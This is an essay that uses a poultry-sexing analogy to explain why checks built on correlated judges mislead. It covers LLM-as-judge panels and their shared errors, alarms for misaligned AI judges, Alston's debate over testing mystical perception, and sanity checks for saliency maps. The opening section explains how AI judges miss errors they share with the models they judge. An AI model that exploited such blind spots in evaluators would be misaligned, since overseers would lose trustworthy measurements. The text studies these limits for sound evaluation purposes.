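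But adding more programs would not reveal some kinds of shared mistake. Suppose every program responds to the colour of a chick's down, which matches its sex in 80 per cent of this flock. The programs are right about the colour 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and their errors about it are independent. The farmer's equations will then fit perfectly and give accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the programs' accuracies at telling the sex are only 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62. She has calculated how well each program tracks whatever they all respond to, and has assumed that this is the chick's sex.

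Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if different companies had built them. Better models are therefore not necessarily more independent judges.

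Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong about fewer than one. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, barely more often than its best member, whereas Kohli calculated that a panel of independent judges would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

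Some of these errors may not be real errors, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about. But most of the gap remained after adjusting for the difficulty of each pair. Dawid and Skene's method and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. These methods only change how votes are combined, so they could not supply the independent opinions that the panel lacked.

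### An alarm that assumes no independence

Another approach is to work out only what the judges' answers logically rule out. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two judges who disagree cannot both be perfect, while two who agree about everything could both be entirely right or both be entirely wrong.

Counting how often a single judge gives each answer reveals little about its accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, considers a judge who answers ten questions, each with the answer a or b. Before anyone sees the judge's answers, there are 286 possible combinations of how many questions have a as the correct answer, how many of those the judge gets right, and how many of the rest it gets right. If the judge answers a four times and b six times,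 only 35 remain. But these include every score from zero to ten, since any number of the four a's and any number of the six b's could be right.

Comparing two judges whose totals differ rules out more possibilities. Corrada-Emmanuel used 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a judge sees two models' answers to a question and picks one or calls a tie. The benchmark's creators preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred the first 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties.

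One can tell without reading any of the answers that GPT-4 and the creators were not both right about more than two-thirds of the cases in every category. If they had been, the first answer could have been better in at most 5 cases, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times. There could have been at most 4 real ties, because GPT-4 called 3. The second answer could have been better in at most 14 cases, because the creators chose it 10 times. That makes at most 23 cases, but there were 25 comparisons.

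Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off for any threshold above 46 per cent, but this seems wrong. If the first answer was really better 6 times, the second 15 times, and the other 4 were ties, both judges could have been right about at least two-thirds of each category.

If the questions have correct answers, such an alarm goes off only when at least one judge is at fault, but it does not identify which one. It also does not go off when all the judges agree on the same wrong answers, as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges. Adding a proposed answer key does not remove these limits, because the logic treats the key as one more judge. If the key conflicts with the other judges, the error may be in the key or in their answers.

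### How much outside truth is enough

A judge's mistakes are easy to correct for if someone has checked the judge against known answers. Suppose the check shows that a judge approves 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of incorrect ones, and the judge then approves 41 per cent of a model's answers. If a share s of those answers is correct, then 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.41, so s = 0.3, or 30 per cent. Reporting the judge's approval rate as the model's accuracy would overstate it by 11 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that researchers commonly report the uncorrected figure.

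But the two error rates may be different for another model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. If a second model is also right 30 per cent of the time but makes mistakes much like the judge's own, the judge might approve half of its wrong answers and 62 per cent of its answers overall. Correcting that approval rate with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 60 per cent, twice the true figure.

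Known answers about one model therefore may not help with another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, and proposes reporting a range of possible scores wherever the known cases do not cover the agent being tested. Its procedure has not yet been tried on real evaluations. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that, when the supply of known answers is fixed, using them to measure and correct the errors of a whole panel of judges is usually better than using them to pick the most accurate few.

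How much outside truth people need depends on what else they know. The farmer could settle her question with a chick or two because she already knew that her programs' errors were independent. With AI judges, the number of known answers required may fall by much less. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of correcting its bias can reduce that number by more than half.

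## Checks drawn from a practice's own beliefs: the dispute over mystical perception

The poultry farmer could wait for a few chicks to grow up, but a religious community deciding whether a vision came from God has nothing comparable to wait for. It therefore compares the vision with what it already believes about God. Alston considered this a real check. His critics thought a community could check visions this way for centuries without discovering that it had been wrong from the start.

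*Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Religion* (Peterson and VanArragon, 2020) includes an exchange between Alston and one of these critics, Evan Fales. Alston's main example is a Swiss man he calls Bonnet, whose account William James had published. Bonnet saw and heard nothing, but he felt God's goodness and power penetrate him. He also felt God answer his prayer by telling him to do God's will from day to day, in humility and poverty. Christians can easily accept this report because they already believe that God is good and powerful and values humility.

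### Where the doctrine came from

The objection to this procedure is that Christians screen reports of God using a doctrine they base partly on earlier reports. If the doctrine is false, they will accept new reports that share its errors and reject the ones that could have corrected it.

Alston granted both premises. Anyone who screens reports with a false doctrine will let some false reports through, wherever the doctrine came from. The doctrine's origin matters because it determines whether the doctrine can serve as an independent standard. Suppose a museum owns ten paintings attributed to an obscure artist, and its curators judge new finds by comparing them with these ten. If one forger painted six of them, the curators will tend to accept the forger's other paintings and reject the artist's own work. Each forgery they accept will make them more confident about the artist's style. They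 could find the mistake by dating the canvases, but probably not by comparing more paintings.

The value of checking a mystical report against Christian doctrine depends largely on how much of the doctrine has support other than mystical reports. *Can Mystical Experience be a Perception of God?* (1999), a critical essay on Alston's book, argues that revelation consists mostly of other people's mystical beliefs, with a few exceptions such as the disciples' inference from an empty tomb that Jesus had risen. Alston thought that Christian belief also had support from philosophical arguments and from inferences about the best explanation of events. If these succeed, they give the doctrine some authority independent of mystical reports, and a report's agreement with the doctrine is then stronger evidence for the report.

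Doctrine may also influence the experiences themselves. In *Do Mystics See God?* (2000), Fales suspects that the experiences of Teresa of Avila, a sixteenth-century Spanish nun, drew much of their content from the Scripture that she and her superiors already accepted. If so, we would expect her reports to agree with Scripture whether or not God had any part in her experiences.

Alston replied that people check sense perception in the same way. The man at the hedge, for example, relied on what he knew about gates and zoos. Alston argued that anyone who accepts this but objects to the Christian version is applying a double standard.

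The 1999 essay answers that people who rely on their senses can always investigate further and compare what they find, whereas mystics have no such methods. This matters when background beliefs are wrong. Europeans once believed that all swans were white, and they could reasonably have dismissed the first traveller who reported a black one. But other travellers could go to Australia and look, and their reports eventually overturned the belief. If a community rejects every report that God is indifferent to human beings because it conflicts with doctrine, the thousandth such report will count for no more than the first. Christians have changed their doctrines many times, so this is a matter of degree. How far a community can trust its screening of reports depends on whether enough rejected reports could ever change the doctrine.

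### What Gale and Fales wanted instead

Gale (1994), in *Why Alston's Mystical Doxastic Practice Is Subjective*, argued that an experience can justify beliefs about something outside the mind only if people can test those beliefs. Sense perception meets this requirement, he said, because people can investigate whether an object caused the experience in the right way, whether other perceivers agree, and whether predictions based on the experience come true. Gale thought that these three tests did not depend on sensory qualities such as colours and sounds, so non-sensory perception should meet them too.

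Alston himself accepts that nobody knows how God would produce a mystical experience and that nobody can predict who will have one, since God is supposed to appear to whom he chooses. Agreement between observers cannot serve as a test, because there are no conditions in which everyone with working faculties should perceive God. A morel that only one person can find was probably never there, but if God is everywhere, the failure of fifty people to perceive him does not show that he was absent. Alston mentions humility and compassion as qualities that make people more receptive, but he admits that there is no reliable public test for humility and that no list of qualities would guarantee the experience.

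Gale also asked how anyone could know that two mystics had perceived the same thing. Two people looking at a tree can tell that it is one tree from its location and their own. God has no location, so this method can't show whether two mystics perceived one being or two similar ones. Alston replied that people often use background beliefs to identify things. Someone recognises a friend's house because she believes that no other house in the neighbourhood looks like it, and Christians identify God in a similar way. This answers Gale's question, but it means that Bonnet needed Christian beliefs to conclude that God had answered him, as well as to check the answer.

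Fales based his demand for tests on causation. Someone perceives a thing only if that thing helps to cause her experience in a suitable way, and any experience has more than one possible cause. People have to cross-check to find out which one produced it. They can vary the conditions and see what makes a difference, look for other effects the supposed cause should have had, or trace the mechanism connecting the cause with the experience. If a man finds his cat dead and skinned on the lawn, he can test a nearby knife for cat's blood, look for fingerprints and question the neighbours. Fales thought people do much the same without noticing whenever they see a refrigerator, because their brains combine sight, touch and past experience in ways that rule out other explanations.

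One of Alston's replies was that cross-checking can identify the causes of an experience but can't show which of them the person perceived. Light, the retina and the optic nerve all help to cause the experience of seeing a dog, but the person sees only the dog. Alston thought that people could learn which kind of cause counts as the thing perceived only by studying cases they already accept as real perception, so a critic who accepts no cases of perceiving God cannot say what role God would have to play in causing the experience. Fales answered that believers do accept such cases and should be able to use them to describe God's role in a testable way, but that they had never done so.

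Alston also pointed out that all cross-checking relies on the senses. Fales let people check one sense experience against others, yet he accused mystics of begging the question when they appealed to other mystical experiences. The complaint is fair against anyone who requires mystics to prove from outside that their practice is reliable, which nobody can do for the senses either. But Fales had set aside doubts about the senses as a whole and was asking whether people can tell true outputs from false ones within a practice. Even if two practices are equally circular, one can give people far more chances to discover a mistake.

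### Epistemic imperialism

Alston's main reply to both critics was that they judged one practice by the standards of another, which he called "epistemic imperialism". If a woman says she feels excited, nobody rejects her report because other people in the room are not excited. Nobody uses eyesight to check whether a mathematical intuition is true. Alston granted that the conditions sense perception meets are sufficient for learning about the world, but he saw no reason to think them necessary. He observed that some cooks produce excellent dishes by following recipes and others by improvising, and that some people solve mathematical problems by set procedures and others by sudden insight.

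Alston's last two comparisons help his critics more than they help him. A diner can taste the improvised dish as easily as the other one, and a mathematician can check a solution however someone thought of it. His examples show that there are many ways to produce a good result, but people can recognise it without relying on the method used.

Introspection is a better example, because nobody else can observe the woman's excitement. The 1999 essay replies that she is reporting on her own mind, whereas God is supposed to be accessible to many people, so it is reasonable to ask whether they agree. Chen and Zhang note that demands for public checks are a bigger problem for Alston than for philosophers who hold that an experience of God's presence is enough by itself for prima facie justification. Alston modelled his theory of justification on sense perception, so he had to argue that public verification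 was not an essential part of the model.

Gale worried that if only participants could decide what their experiences were of, nobody could challenge any practice. He gives the example of some existentialists, who take boredom to be a perception of Nothingness. Alston could partly answer this worry because he gave initial trust only to socially established practices. He also conceded that the lack of public tests made Christian mystical practice epistemically inferior to sense perception, but not so inferior that it lost its prima facie justification.

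Alston also objected to Gale's claim that beliefs about God are unverifiable. To verify a belief is to show by any method that it is true, so Alston said that Christians had verified a report if it passed their own tests. But the curators in the museum would not have verified a forgery by comparing it with six other forgeries. Unless the beliefs used in a community's tests are largely true, passing those tests does not show that a report is true.

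### Would the same explanation excuse an unreliable practice?

Alston rejected the demand for sensory-style tests and explained why mystical reports would fail them. Physical things behave in regular, discoverable ways, so an observer can say when others ought to see them. The divine realm, as mystical practice and other sources describe it, has no such regularities. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect these tests to work "even if MP [mystical practice] is as reliable as you please".

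Gale replied that explaining why a practice fails a requirement does not help the practice to meet it. That is true, but Alston could answer that the explanation shows that the requirement is the wrong one. If nobody would find regularities even in a reliable practice, failing to find them is little or no evidence that the practice is unreliable. Suppose that the chance of finding none is 95 per cent if the practice is reliable and 98 per cent if it is not. Someone who initially gave the practice a 50 per cent chance of being reliable would still give it a 49 per cent chance after an unsuccessful search.

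The same explanation would also excuse an unreliable practice. The villagers who look for lost goats in the places they see in dreams might say that a spirit sends the dreams when it pleases, and sends false ones to anyone who keeps a tally. If this were true, a tally full of errors would be no reason to give up the dreams, but the villagers could give this explanation even if it were false. They would also have learned about the spirit's habits from the dreams, much as Christians learned that God appears to whom he chooses partly from people who reported that he had appeared to them.

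So Alston can reasonably use his explanation to block an argument against mystical practice, but it does not support the practice. Fales compared him to someone who proposes lowering the standard of evidence for crimes that are hard to prove, when we should instead admit that we do not know who did it. The comparison is not quite fair, since Alston claimed only that belief was permissible until someone found sufficient reason against it. But it does show a weakness in his position. If a defeater would be hard to find, believers, like the people of Epistopia, learn little from not knowing of one.

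### Five practices that each pass their own checks

Believers in other religions can defend their practices in the same way. Suppose five established mystical practices each have their own doctrine and tests, and each passes its own tests, but they contradict one another so widely that at most one can be reliable. Their probabilities of being reliable then add up to at most 1, so the average is at most 0.2. If there is a 25 per cent chance that none is reliable, the average is 0.15.

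One of the five practices could still be much more probable than the rest if there were independent reasons in its favour. Alston defended his view in what he called the worst case, in which nobody has such reasons. Passing its own tests does not set any practice apart, because the others pass theirs too. Neither does the personal growth that Christians regard as a sign of contact with God, because other traditions report the same kind of transformation, as the 1999 essay points out. If one practice failed its own tests badly enough to be ruled out, the maximum average probability of the other four would rise to 0.25.

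Alston admitted that this was the most serious difficulty for his position. A Russian article on his approach, *Философская теология как практика. Подход Уильяма Олстона* (Karpov, 2023), illustrates the difficulty with witnesses to a street robbery who contradict one another about everything except that a robbery took place. The police have no reason to trust one witness more than another, so for now they should not accept any of the accounts.

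Alston answered that witnesses all rely on the same practice, sense perception, so the police may be able to settle the matter with footprints or a camera, whereas nobody has a neutral procedure for settling a conflict between religions. Even if one mystical practice were reliable, its members could not show it, so their failure to do so is no reason to give it up. He compared them with psychoanalysts and behaviourists who disagree about neurosis when nobody can show which school is right. It would hardly be irrational for a therapist to keep working in the tradition she knew. He also imagined cultures that perceived the physical world in fundamentally different ways, each with equal success. A member of one would have no good reason to switch to another and could not stop perceiving altogether. Alston concluded that it is rational for a Christian to continue in Christian practice and hope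 that the contradictions will be resolved in time.

The 1999 essay objects that researchers could compare therapies by counting how many patients recover. It also argues that cultures with equally successful ways of perceiving would probably agree about most ordinary facts but describe them differently, whereas religions disagree about whether ultimate reality is a person. These are good objections to the examples, but Alston could drop them both and keep his main point, that people sometimes have to continue without being able to show they have chosen well.

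Schellenberg (1994), in *Religious Experience and Religious Diversity*, relies on the principle that someone who is justified in believing a claim has a justification for believing whatever she knows to follow from it. Suppose a Christian is justified in believing that the ultimate reality is a person who loves her, and knows that if this is true, a Buddhist who experiences it as impersonal is wrong. By Schellenberg's principle, she then has a justification for thinking him wrong, even though in Alston's worst case she has no independent reason to prefer her experience to his. The Buddhist could reason the same way about her. This resembles ruling out the possibility that a wall is white but lit by red lights just by reasoning from the belief that it is red. If this seems too easy a way to refute a rival, that is a reason to doubt that either of them was fully justified at the start.

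Adams questioned whether only one of the practices could be reliable. He noted that physical objects looked no different to him after he came to believe George Berkeley's idealist theory of what they are. Just as people can rely on their eyes while disagreeing about the nature of matter, many Christians who disagree about theology form similar beliefs about God forgiving or guiding them. Adams therefore thought a believer could grant that another religion's practice put people in touch with something real without accepting its doctrines, or even having an opinion about which of its beliefs were right.

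Alston thought one could hardly call a practice reliable without accepting its doctrine, since the practice uses that doctrine to test reports. Adams can avoid this only by asking for less than Alston meant by reliability. Two practices that contradict each other on more than 40 per cent of the same questions cannot both be right on at least 80 per cent of them. Both could still be right about a good deal, and if that is enough, the limit of 0.2 no longer applies. But saying only that a practice is right about some things, without saying which, gives little reason to accept any particular belief it produces.

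Karpov accepts that it can be practically rational to stay in one's own practice, but denies that this removes the difficulty. He changes the robbery story so that there are five witnesses, each representing a whole practice, and the investigator can learn about the crime only from them. She may choose to study one account in depth, but however carefully she does so, she should not think it very likely to be true, because she knows about the other four.

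If a reliable practice produces true beliefs 90 per cent of the time, an unreliable one does so 20 per cent of the time, and a given practice has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, then the chance that one of its beliefs is true is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34 per cent. Alston conceded that religious diversity lowers the status of beliefs in any one religion. Schellenberg found his reasons for this concession unclear, but a calculation like this one supplies a reason. If the hiker in the fog had five conflicting maps, it might still be sensible to follow the one already in her hand, but she should not trust it enough to step off a ledge in the dark because it shows a path there.

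The five witnesses at least agree that there was a robbery, and one might similarly argue that mystics everywhere agree that something exists beyond the natural world. But as with the programs that all responded to the colour of a chick's down, the mystics' agreement might have a common cause other than the truth, such as some feature of the human brain. The witnesses' agreement is better evidence because the police know how people come to see robberies.

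### Tests that a mystical practice could fail

Teresa of Avila used four tests to distinguish visions sent by God from those produced by melancholy or by Satan. She asked whether the experience improved the person's conduct and brought inner peace, whether the memory of it stayed vivid, whether it agreed with Scripture, and whether her confessor approved. Fales objects that the mystic or her community largely controls whether she passes such tests. A proper cross-check, he says, can fail because of "an uncooperative tester-independent world".

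He overstates this a little. A nun cannot become peaceful just by deciding to, and a confessor can reject her claim. These tests can expose a fraud, or someone whose visions leave her cruel and frightened. But a calming vision that agrees with Scripture might also have a natural cause, and ruling that out would require evidence that only God produces such visions. If a vision contradicts Scripture, one of the two must be wrong, and the community decides in advance which one to reject.

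Alston also tests whether the person would have come up with the content alone. A shepherd fails this test if his vision is in his own words and about things he heard in church. If he reported a detailed doctrine that he could never have heard, his critics would have to explain how he came by it, though the doctrine might still be false.

A community could also compare what different people say God has told them. According to the 1999 essay, Alston acknowledged in his book that such messages vary wildly and that many contradict each other. As with the villagers' dreams, counting the contradictions would set an upper limit on the accuracy of the messages, provided members included the reports they had rejected on doctrinal grounds.

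Fales thought that prophecy offered the best test, because ordinary observers can see whether a predicted event happens. He set five conditions. The event must be unlikely in itself, the prophet and his followers must be unable to bring it about, and the prophecy must demonstrably come before it. The wording must also be too specific to fit many outcomes, and someone outside the tradition must confirm that the event happened. One also has to count the failures, because a prophet who makes 200 independent predictions, each with a 2 per cent chance of coming true by luck, has about a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

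Fales knew of no recorded prophecy that clearly met all five conditions, and he thought that several in the Bible had proved false. Alston did not discuss prophecy in his reply. His charge of imperialism would have little force here, since a prophecy about a battle or a flood is a claim about things people can see. Prophecy therefore offers external validation, but only for some of the practice's claims. A run of failures would discredit a prophet and cast doubt on the practice that endorsed him, but it would not show whether God had comforted Bonnet, who predicted nothing.

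Researchers can also investigate what causes the experiences. Fales cites the anthropologist I. M. Lewis, who found that mystics in many cultures tend to report experiences that serve their own social interests or those of their group. He also cites evidence that small seizures in the temporal lobes can produce powerful mystical experiences. Alston doubted that such findings covered every case, because Lewis had concentrated on possession cults and many people who feel God's presence are not in a trance. Alston added that God might be an earlier cause of the experience, just as a tree causes someone to see it by way of events in her brain.

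Fales replied that one could say the same about a car radiator that cracks on a cold night, since nobody knows every detail of how it happened. He also asked why God would appear as Jesus to Christians and as Brahman to Hindus. If mystics' reports depended only on the doctrines they had grown up with, that would be a strong reason to think the experiences did not indicate what God is like. Researchers can look for this pattern by comparing people from different traditions, but they cannot do the more direct experiment of changing what God is like to see whether the reports change too.

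## The randomisation tests for saliency maps

Researchers can test a saliency map by randomising the network's weights and making the map again, an experiment that has no equivalent for mystics. If the network now behaves quite differently but the map looks the same, the map can hardly have shown what the network relied on. Adebayo and colleagues based their 2018 tests on this idea. Some popular methods failed, and researchers have since worked out why and argued about whether the test itself contributed to the failures.

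### From a class score to a picture

An image classifier uses the brightness of the pixels to compute a score for each class, such as "goldfinch" or "baboon", and picks the class with the highest score. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of one of these scores. For each pixel xᵢ, the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. Backpropagation computes these rates by working back from the score through the network, layer by layer. The pixels with the largest gradients stand out on the map.

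Suppose a network takes two pixels, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and passes them to two units. One computes h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and the other h₂ = x₁ + x₂, and each outputs zero if its result is negative, a cut-off known as a ReLU. Here h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 4, so if the score is 2h₁ − h₂, it equals 6. As long as both units stay above zero, the score equals 3x₁ − 3x₂, so its gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −3 for the second.

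Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. In the example this gives 9 and −3, which add up to the score, so the map shows how much each pixel contributed rather than how sensitive the score is to it. Integrated Gradients, a more elaborate version, averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between those two images.

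Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass by discarding negative signals at every ReLU. In the example, h₂ lowers the score, so the method passes back only the signal from h₁, which gives 4 and −2. On photographs, plain gradients tend to look like static, while Guided Backpropagation produces crisp drawings of the object.

Suppose someone changes the last set of weights so that the score becomes h₁ − 2h₂. This simplifies to −3x₂, so the first pixel no longer affects the score.

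| Method | Map when the score is 2h₁ − h₂ | Map when the score is h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −3 | 0, −3 |
| Gradient × input | 9, −3 | 0, −3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4, −2 | 2, −1 |

The new Guided Backpropagation map is the old one at half strength. Software normally rescales maps before displaying them, so a viewer would see no difference, and the first pixel would still seem to matter most. The map would have looked different if h₂ had begun to raise the score, but in a large network such changes tend to average out.

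Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of a network. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and maps how strongly each filter responds at each place. Grad-CAM weights each filter's map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, which people stretch to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying this heat map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

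Before 2018, people judged these methods largely by whether their maps looked right. A map of a bird photograph that outlined the bird seemed better than one full of specks. In their NeurIPS talk slides, Adebayo and colleagues called this confirmation bias, since a map can make sense to people without reflecting the evidence behind the prediction. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, suggest why few people noticed the problem. People could easily blame the network when a map looked unreasonable, because they had no correct map to compare it with. Each standard test image also contains only one kind of object, so a method that outlines whatever is in the picture will usually outline the right thing.

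### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the layer that produces the class scores and worked back towards the input, making a new map at each step, until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were, which can show which layers a map depends on.

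"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned from its training data. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained new networks on them. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should look different for a network trained on shuffled labels than for one trained on the true labels.

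The largest experiments used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomised it in 17 steps. The label test used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. When trained on the true labels, the two networks classified 99.2 and 98.7 per cent of new digits correctly. Drawing the random weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell-shaped one did not change the results.

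They compared maps by eye and with several measures. Rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value, with or without their signs, and compares the two rankings. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the patterns in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Another measure compares the directions of edges in each part of the map. To find out how unrelated maps score, they compared real maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average scores were within 0.005 of zero for all three methods they tried. A high score therefore meant that two maps had something in common, but not what it was.

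The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the weights or labels were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps still showed the outline of the object after the upper layers were randomised and the predictions became meaningless. In one example, which used a network for estimating a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the Guided Backpropagation maps looked almost identical for the trained network and one with entirely random weights. A radiologist could not have used this map to check whether the network had learned anything.

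With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the object stayed visible in the maps after the weights were randomised, and the maps were still considerably similar to the originals by SSIM. But their rank correlation with the originals fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

The two measures can disagree because multiplying the gradients by the input preserves where a map is strong but not its signs. For example, four pixels might have brightness 9, 1, 8 and 2, and two sets of random gradients might each contain only +1s and −1s. The products might then be 9, −1, −8, 2 and −9, 1, −8, 2. If the signs are ignored, the maps have a rank correlation of 1 and look identical to a viewer who sees only which pixels are bright. With the signs, the correlation is −0.2.

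Specialists have summarised these results differently. Sixt and colleagues write that only Guided Backpropagation was reported to fail in 2018, whereas Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, count Integrated Gradients among the failures. The slides from the 2018 talk support the second reading, since they show Integrated Gradients beside Guided Backpropagation, with "No!" as the answer to whether explanations change when predictions do.

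### Edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, standard image software that marks where brightness changes sharply. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, so it cannot explain any network's decision. Yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps and often marks features that a person would consider relevant, such as the outline of a bird when the task is to recognise the bird.

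They also showed how a network that has learned nothing can produce a saliency map with edges in it. Their example network has a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position, and a score that adds up all the outputs. Changing one pixel affects the nine filter positions that cover it, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights at those positions where the ReLU is on. In a patch of even sky, the ReLU is either on at all nine positions or off at all nine, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near the edge of a wing, the ReLU is on at some positions and off at others, so the gradient changes. The edge therefore shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are, except in special cases.

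The resemblance doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is an edge detector, since similar pictures can be made in different ways. But research by Robert Geirhos and others, cited by Sixt and colleagues, gives another reason to distrust maps made of outlines. It found that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. If a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, the network will classify it as an elephant. A viewer would find a neat outline of the cat convincing as an explanation, even though the classification didn't depend on it.

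### Why Guided Backpropagation gives back the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why the outlines survive. A Guided Backpropagation map is a sum of first-layer filters, each multiplied by the signal passed back to it from the layers above. Only active filters contribute, and a filter w is active on an image patch x only if w·x is positive, meaning that the two point in roughly the same direction. An ordinary gradient includes both positive and negative signals, but Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, so it adds up filters that all point roughly towards the patch.

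A patch of two pixels, drawn as an arrow pointing east, illustrates this. Suppose there are eight filters of equal length at evenly spaced angles, and four are active, at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees to the north and south of east. If all four receive a signal of +1, their northward and southward parts cancel and the sum points due east, like the patch. If the two northern filters receive +1 and the two southern ones −1, the gradient points due north and has no eastward part. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative signals, so its sum points north-east, halfway between the gradient and the patch. With hundreds of filters, the positive signals fall about equally on both sides of the patch, so the sum points in almost exactly the same direction as the patch.

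Nie and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. They proved that, given enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain, while the ordinary gradient is random noise. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. They also argued that adding more random layers changes little.

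Small filters are essential because, when each unit is connected to the whole image, there are too many directions for the filters to cover. Nie and colleagues tried this with up to 70,000 units on a shrunken photograph and still got a worse result than a convolutional network with 64 filters gave.

After training, only part of the image is recovered. Filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. This leaves a clean drawing of the object. The drawing does not depend on the class because, in VGG-16, the trained network examined, every unit in the first layer after the convolutional ones produces nearly the same picture, and the final layers can only mix these copies in different proportions.

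Nie and colleagues checked this by combining trained and random layers. As they loaded more trained convolutional layers, the background gradually disappeared. Also loading the trained final layers made almost no difference. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map still showed the same panda.

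So the method does depend on the weights in the early layers, and the 2018 paper made it look less sensitive than it is. Sixt and colleagues report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in that paper's code, which kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were randomised. In their own experiments, the maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer, so that part of the 2018 finding holds. It is unclear how much the bug contributed to the two matching X-ray maps.

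Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in several other methods that alter the backward pass, including a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). DeepLIFT was the only such method they tested that passed. They used 200 validation images on each of three networks, and the failing methods had SSIM scores close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had been randomised.

Sixt and colleagues had a different explanation for LRP. The version they studied passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices makes different signals point the same way. For example, the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns them into (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are about 37 degrees apart. A second multiplication reduces the angle to about 13 degrees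 and a third to about 4. After enough layers, the map is the same whatever signal started at the top of the network, except for its overall strength, which rescaling removes. They proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. Their proof does not cover Guided Backpropagation, for which they relied on Nie and colleagues.

### Should the digit have disappeared?

If a network is trained to read digits, the right map presumably marks the digit. A random network may respond to the same strokes, because the picture contains nothing else. Similar maps from the two networks might therefore both be right. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the choice of task confounds the test because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use. ImageNet has a similar problem, because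 most of its photographs show one object in the middle.

They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random network would have no reason to favour. In one, they erased the bottom half of about 50 per cent of the digits and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete. Its Guided Backpropagation maps of complete digits differed clearly from those of a random network. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99 per cent accuracy. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

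Yona and Greenfeld also placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of five classes. The network was right about 77 per cent of the time. Its map marked the espresso and left out the baboon, while the map for a random network marked both. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally well on all these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in the test to prefer either method.

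Yona and Greenfeld present only example maps, without similarity scores, but the maps differ in the direction one would expect. The differences show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the network, but not that it responds to the final layers, because the trained networks were compared with entirely random ones or with networks trained for something else. Changes in the convolutional layers could therefore explain the differences. On Nie and colleagues' account, those layers would learn to filter out baboons if baboons never affected the answer.

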